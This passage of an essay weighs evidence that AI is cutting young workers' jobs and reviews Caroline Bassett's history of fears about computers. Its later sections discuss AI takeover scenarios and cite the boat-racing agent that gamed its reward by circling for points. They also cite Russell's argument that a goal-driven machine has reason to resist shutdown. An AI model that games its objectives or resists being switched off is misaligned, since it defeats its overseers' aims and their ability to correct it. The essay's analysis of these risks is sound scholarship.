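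Education is a more serious problem. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates after the pandemic would look like an effect of AI. When the economists adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap falls to 9. In a second sample it falls to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. They argue that AI is best at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. They therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

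The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. About 13 of those 30 points only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 were lost after late 2022, by which time the decline should have stopped if it were only a return to normal.

The weakest point is that the pattern is much fainter in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, so some young people may have gone to small new companies that ADP does not cover.

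Other researchers also disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) noted that Johnston and Makridis, using data up to 2024, found employment growing in the sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found in government records that exposed industries began hiring fewer young people immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of that decline may have started earlier. The speed of the drop is a reason to be cautious about blaming AI, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, think remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires.

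The Budget Lab at Yale University studies the whole workforce and has found much less. Its researchers compare how fast Americans' mix of occupations has changed since November 2022 with how fast it changed when computers and the internet spread. In October 2025 they found that the mix was changing slightly faster, but that this had begun before AI came into wide use, according to the findings reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). By June 2026 they still saw no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, though they did find a somewhat sharper effect in the first months than earlier technologies had produced.

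The Yale and Stanford results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in 2022 about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point gap among so few people amounts to little more than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which would be easy to miss in figures for the whole workforce.

The Yale team has also checked whether unemployed people increasingly come from jobs exposed to AI, and NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that they do not. But a graduate who never got a first job has no previous occupation, so this check would catch layoffs but could easily miss the freeze in hiring that the Stanford group describes.

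Companies' own explanations for layoffs are poor evidence either way. American technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and cited AI for nearly half of them, according to Particle.news. The analyst Franco Scapin thinks the firms use automation as a catch-all excuse. A firm that hired too many people has an obvious reason to blame automation instead.

### Signs of a real break

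If Mokyr and his co-authors are right about why earlier alarms proved wrong, the main question is whether people whom AI keeps out of one kind of work still find another. So far most of them seem to. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, the fall in exposed jobs took about 6 percentage points off total employment, and growth in less exposed jobs made up all but about 2. These figures don't show whether the other jobs were as good or suited people who had trained for something else. The sign of a real break from the past would be that less exposed jobs no longer grew enough to absorb young workers.

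It would also reach older workers. Employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups is now about 10 per cent higher than in late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be replacing what beginners know from books while making experience more valuable. That explanation would no longer be enough if employment also fell among experienced workers in the same occupations, especially where people hand whole tasks to AI.

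Total employment would be harder to interpret. A fall during a recession would prove little, because weak demand destroys jobs even without automation. The Triple Revolution committee could not rule out that explanation. A long fall in employment while output kept growing would be much better evidence for Ford's view.

The most useful test may come when hiring recovers. Since 2022, American firms have been hiring less and losing fewer workers, both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that aren't, which is hardest on people looking for their first job. If young programmers and customer service staff recover along with everyone else, the slump was probably an ordinary one, but if only they are left behind, it will be difficult to blame anything but AI.

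## Fears of AI takeover and the promises of AI

Some people fear something much worse than unemployment, an AI takeover in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes. Nobody can test that fear against payroll records, so doubters rely heavily on history. They argue that people have always been frightened of their machines, and that the machines have not taken over yet. Bassett does not make this argument herself, though her book contains plenty of material for it.

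### Eight forms of anti-computing

Bassett sorts hostility to computers into eight forms. She calls the list provisional, and some people she showed it to wanted to add one or two.

1. Control technology: computers, or whoever runs them, will control everyone else.
2. Computers becoming more lively: machines will replace people, at work or altogether.
3. The hollowing-out of everyday life: people will lose privacy, attention and real company.
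4. The threat to human culture: code and data will crowd out stories, art and local differences.
5. The general accident: complex systems will cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.
6. Horrible humans: computers let people get away with behaving badly.
7. Standardisation and quantification: calculation will replace judgement.
8. Too much information: people will collect more than they can interpret.

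The fear of AI takeover fits three of these. One is computers as control technology, which covers the question of whether humans or machines are in charge. Another is computers becoming more lively, which includes the fear that AI will leave humans no place in the future, as well as the fear of office workers losing their jobs to software. The third is the general accident, an idea Bassett takes from the French theorist Paul Virilio, in which neither people nor computers control the outcome, as when automated trading crashes a market. Many AI researchers who worry about takeover have something like this in mind. They imagine a system that pursues a badly chosen goal, rather than one that rebels.

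Bassett thinks most public argument about computers relies on a cruder division, between fearing the machine itself and fearing the "wrong hands" that might hold it. She rejects this division because computers help shape the societies that build them, so neither the computers nor the societies can be the whole cause of the trouble. She also thinks it provides excuses, allowing Mark Zuckerberg to say that culture, not technology, produces the violence on social media platforms, and allowing governments that have encouraged racial hatred to blame the platforms.

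Bassett notes that people used to discuss automatic weapons chiefly through *Terminator*-style fantasies and now discuss real ones. Someone who fears the machine worries that it will pick the wrong target before an officer can stop it, while someone who fears its owners worries about a government that can kill without soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. The two dangers are connected because an army buys such a weapon for its speed, and that speed removes the officer from the decision. Neither the army nor the manufacturer could fairly put all the blame on the other.

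But the two fears call for different remedies, which can work against each other. A weapon that never hit the wrong target would reassure people who fear the machine, but it would also be very useful to a tyrant. So the distinction between them still helps in choosing safeguards, even if Bassett is right that it is a poor way to assign blame.

### New gods and a mechanical therapist

Bassett discusses takeover mostly through writing about the "singularity", the supposed moment when technology changes humans into something new or AI leaves them behind. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could copy themselves and get out of control, and he proposed giving up some lines of research. Bassett, who dates the warning to the 1990s, observes that people are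 now repeating it about AI. She attributes its appeal to a familiar picture of the computer as standing against "us". She does not examine Joy's argument that these technologies differ from earlier ones because they can copy themselves and keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

Bassett criticizes the enthusiasts more sharply. She writes that faith in computing, at its most ardent, becomes almost religious, a desire for "new gods" to solve the problems of an old order. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward in 1988 to the end of the human and the rise of its artificial successors. One can reasonably distrust people who talk like this, especially if they are selling something, but their tone is poor evidence about what machines will be able to do.

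Bassett also notices that popular accounts slide from the power of AI to its consciousness, although many researchers try to keep the two apart. A machine could be dangerous without being conscious, just as a chess program can beat its opponent without feeling any hostility. Bassett herself remarks that she means "hostile" metaphorically when she applies it to a future AI. Confusing power with consciousness makes takeover too easy to dismiss, because any good argument against machine consciousness would then seem to rule it out.

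Bassett's longest study of a fear of AI concerns Joseph Weizenbaum, who did not fear machine overlords. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It usually ran a script called DOCTOR, which imitated a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers. Such therapists reflect a patient's words back, so the program could turn a typed statement into a question and seem attentive with only a small stock of replies. Weizenbaum chose the role for convenience. To his horror, some psychiatrists thought the program could grow into a nearly automatic form of therapy, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

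Weizenbaum responded with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He accused AI researchers of equating rationality with logic, which made real conflicts between people look like failures of communication that information handling could fix. He argued that people know some things only because they have bodies and because other people have treated them as human. He concluded that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers could do them. Because people had confided in ELIZA, a feeble program, he feared that they would hand over their autonomy before any machine was capable of taking it.

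Bassett thinks Joseph Weizenbaum was a little hard on ELIZA, the chatbot he created. Users told ELIZA stories about themselves, and she suggests that some may have understood themselves better by doing so. She contrasts this with the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, who wanted to produce good conduct by changing people's surroundings. In her view, people can use a computer in ways that go against the logic built into it.

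Language models now do much of what ELIZA's admirers wrongly believed it could do, which has made a good deal of Weizenbaum's scepticism about the technology outdated. His worry about dependence has held up better, and it is now closer to the fear of takeover than Bassett's contrast suggests. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in each, without any machine seizing power.

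Bassett then turns to science fiction, which deals more directly with who owns an artificial mind. In Marge Piercy's *Body of Glass*, a cyborg called Yod defends a town whose citizens prize their freedom. He can love and reason, but his maker owns him and can order him to destroy himself. Paying him wages would mean admitting that he was a citizen. He dies violently and arranges for the destruction of his own kind. Bassett argues that Yod's position depends on who owns him as much as on how he is built, which is another reason to reject the division between the machine and its owners.

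She values such fiction because readers can care about a future without having to believe in it. She thinks the public has never quite believed the warnings of Joy, Bill Gates or Stephen Hawking, and so has never quite cared. Whether the warnings are right, she writes, "is not the issue here". That question became harder to set aside in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement in which they ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

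### Whether an old fear is a false one

The worry that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose is more than sixty years old. Norbert Wiener, an expert whose views on employment helped start the cybernation scare, set it out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines that learn could outperform their designers, as a draughts program already had, and that people might be too slow to notice a mistake and intervene. His most alarming example was a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war as if it were a game. If the rules for winning did not match the country's aims, the machine might destroy the country while winning on points.

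Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, replied in the same journal that year. He argued that a machine has no will and does only what people instruct it to do. This would have been a good answer to someone who feared a robot revolt, but Wiener's war machine is dangerous because it follows its instructions exactly. Samuel did answer an old fear, but his answer should hardly have ended the discussion.

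The computer scientist Stuart Russell responded to a version of the historical argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). An American think tank had given its annual "Luddite Award" to people who warned of an AI apocalypse. Russell thought it odd to call people like Alan Turing and Wiener Luddites, and compared the charge to accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for wanting to control fission. Experts can be wrong, but Russell's case rests on an argument about goals. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it is neither conscious nor malicious, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The argument may still fail, for instance if real AI systems don't pursue goals so single-mindedly or if people can always correct them in time, but the number of earlier panics has no bearing on either possibility.

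A record of fears that did not come true is also weaker evidence about extinction than about jobs. People can look back on earlier fears of human extinction only if humanity survived, so the record would look the same whether the danger had been small or people had been lucky.

Evidence about real systems is more useful. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent, which played for points like Wiener's imaginary war machine, found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

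The researchers wanted the agent to win races, but it learned to do something else. A sceptic can fairly say that a burning boat on a screen is a long way from a takeover. People who study AI systems are the ones to judge whether far more capable systems would do the same where the stakes are higher, and whether anyone could stop them. A historian of automation anxiety can at most explain why the public pictures the danger as a resentful robot.

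In her 2025 interview with Academia Europaea, Bassett said that language models learn their gender bias from people, and that they "have no bodies to ground their assumptions", which is close to what Weizenbaum said about computers. She expects the models to make dominant ideas more dominant and worries about their environmental impact. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Caroline Bassett* lists AI and writing, artificial creativity and the politics of refusal among her current projects. None of this addresses takeover, so applying her history to present fears of it requires an inference from the book and the earlier article.

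Bassett comes closest to addressing AI takeover when she complains, in the same interview, about people who want technology to safeguard "future people" while they overlook the discrimination and threats of the present. Her complaint about where attention goes is fair, but it applies less well to anyone who expects a takeover within a few years, since the victims would be people alive now.

### Automation fever

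Bassett and Roberts call the excited counterpart of automation anxiety "automation fever". People who have it expect automation to transform society soon, and the article is mostly about those on the left. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argue that without automation, a postcapitalist society would have to choose between abundance and freedom. They want the left to speed up automation and demand a universal basic income. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Aaron Bastani promises abundance because, he argues, the technology that revolutionaries lacked in 1917 has now arrived.

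Bassett and Roberts object that these writers expect a tendency within capitalism to move society beyond it, so that conflict between workers and employers no longer drives change. They point out that Srnicek and Williams call their demands belligerent but propose to win them through think tanks and the state. The artist Asger Jorn had already expressed a similar hope in 1958, when he expected automation to wake the "sleeping creator" in everyone.

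The criticism seems a little unfair to Srnicek and Williams, who call automation a political project and do not expect it to deliver anything on its own. Bassett and Roberts discuss a more damaging objection from Frederick Pitts and Ana Dinerstein, who argue that a basic income would leave property and money as they are while taking away the workplace, where workers can organise. Bassett and Roberts agree that automation is not neutral, but they suspect that many workers have already lost the power to organise.

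The philosopher Herbert Marcuse doubted that automation by itself would make people free, even if the machines worked perfectly. In 1965 he thought the end of necessary work was in sight, and to provoke fellow socialists he asked whether everyone was then supposed to go hunting and fishing or write poetry. He believed people in rich societies had already learned to want what industry sold them, so working far less might not make them freer. This overlaps with Arendt's worry about entertainment, but Marcuse's remedy was to change work itself. He wanted production to leave room for imagination and play, so that people could be free while working.

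Bassett and Roberts also predict that each wave of automation will become attached to a grand image older than the machine, and that the machine "as delivered" is bound to fall short of it. One of their examples is the self-driving car, which set off talk of a new age of automation well before the public could use one. Bassett had seen the same thing as a technology journalist, when companies promoted products that did not yet exist. In the University of Cambridge's *What does it means to be human in a technological world?*, she recalls that virtual space in the 1990s seemed to promise new kinds of literature and new forms of life, and says that we got Facebook instead.

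This has been a poor prediction of what AI can do. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well AI would do on four benchmarks a year later, and he compared their answers with the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best score to reach about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it reached about 50 per cent. AI fell slightly short of their forecast on only one benchmark, which tested how easily small changes to an image could make a program misidentify it.

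Their claim is stronger as a prediction about society. Bassett's complaint about Facebook was not that the software failed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will take decades to transform society, because people and organisations adapt slowly however fast the methods improve. They compare it to electricity, which made factories much more productive only after their owners rearranged buildings and work around it. If they are right, AI can go from poor to nearly perfect scores on a benchmark while hospitals and schools change very little.

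This is a forecast too, and the early popularity of chatbots counts against it. The bank UBS estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users about two months after its release. People can be quick to try AI, but reorganising an institution around it takes longer, and deciding who should benefit may take longer still. Bassett and Roberts have a strong case if they mean that no machine will deliver a just society, but they go too far when they say that the technology must disappoint.

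### Anxiety and hope

Bassett and Roberts end the article by saying they would rather keep "a certain level of anxiety", because they suspect that hope depends on it. Bassett helps to explain why in the conclusion of *Anti-computing*, where she borrows the critic Terry Eagleton's distinction between hope, which includes uncertainty, and optimism, which settles for less in return for security. People who feel some unease about where computing is going have a reason to ask for a different kind, whereas an optimist who is sure that the next model will put things right has none.

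In 2020, Bassett followed Amazon's recommendations through 64 books critical of computing, judging them largely by their blurbs. Many were fatalistic, announcing the end of the world with "remarkable cheer", and others offered digital detoxes and similar cures for the individual reader. She opposes treating the problem as one of personal habits or morals, and wants changes to the economic system that determines which computers get built and for whom.

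Bassett had also planned a chapter on people who refuse computers completely but could hardly find any, since even survivalists go online. She has hopes for AI. In the University of Cambridge profile, she says that an AI that wrote Shakespeare would be "deadly", and that she would much rather see it write something that no human would.

The advice doesn't specify how much anxiety is enough, and people can be anxious for years without asking for anything. Bassett judges anger or fear by whether it leads to a demand. Fear of takeover meets that standard when people use it to press for outside checks on AI agents, or for limits on the decisions companies and governments hand to these agents. Weizenbaum was already calling for such limits in 1976, after watching people confide in a program that didn't understand them.
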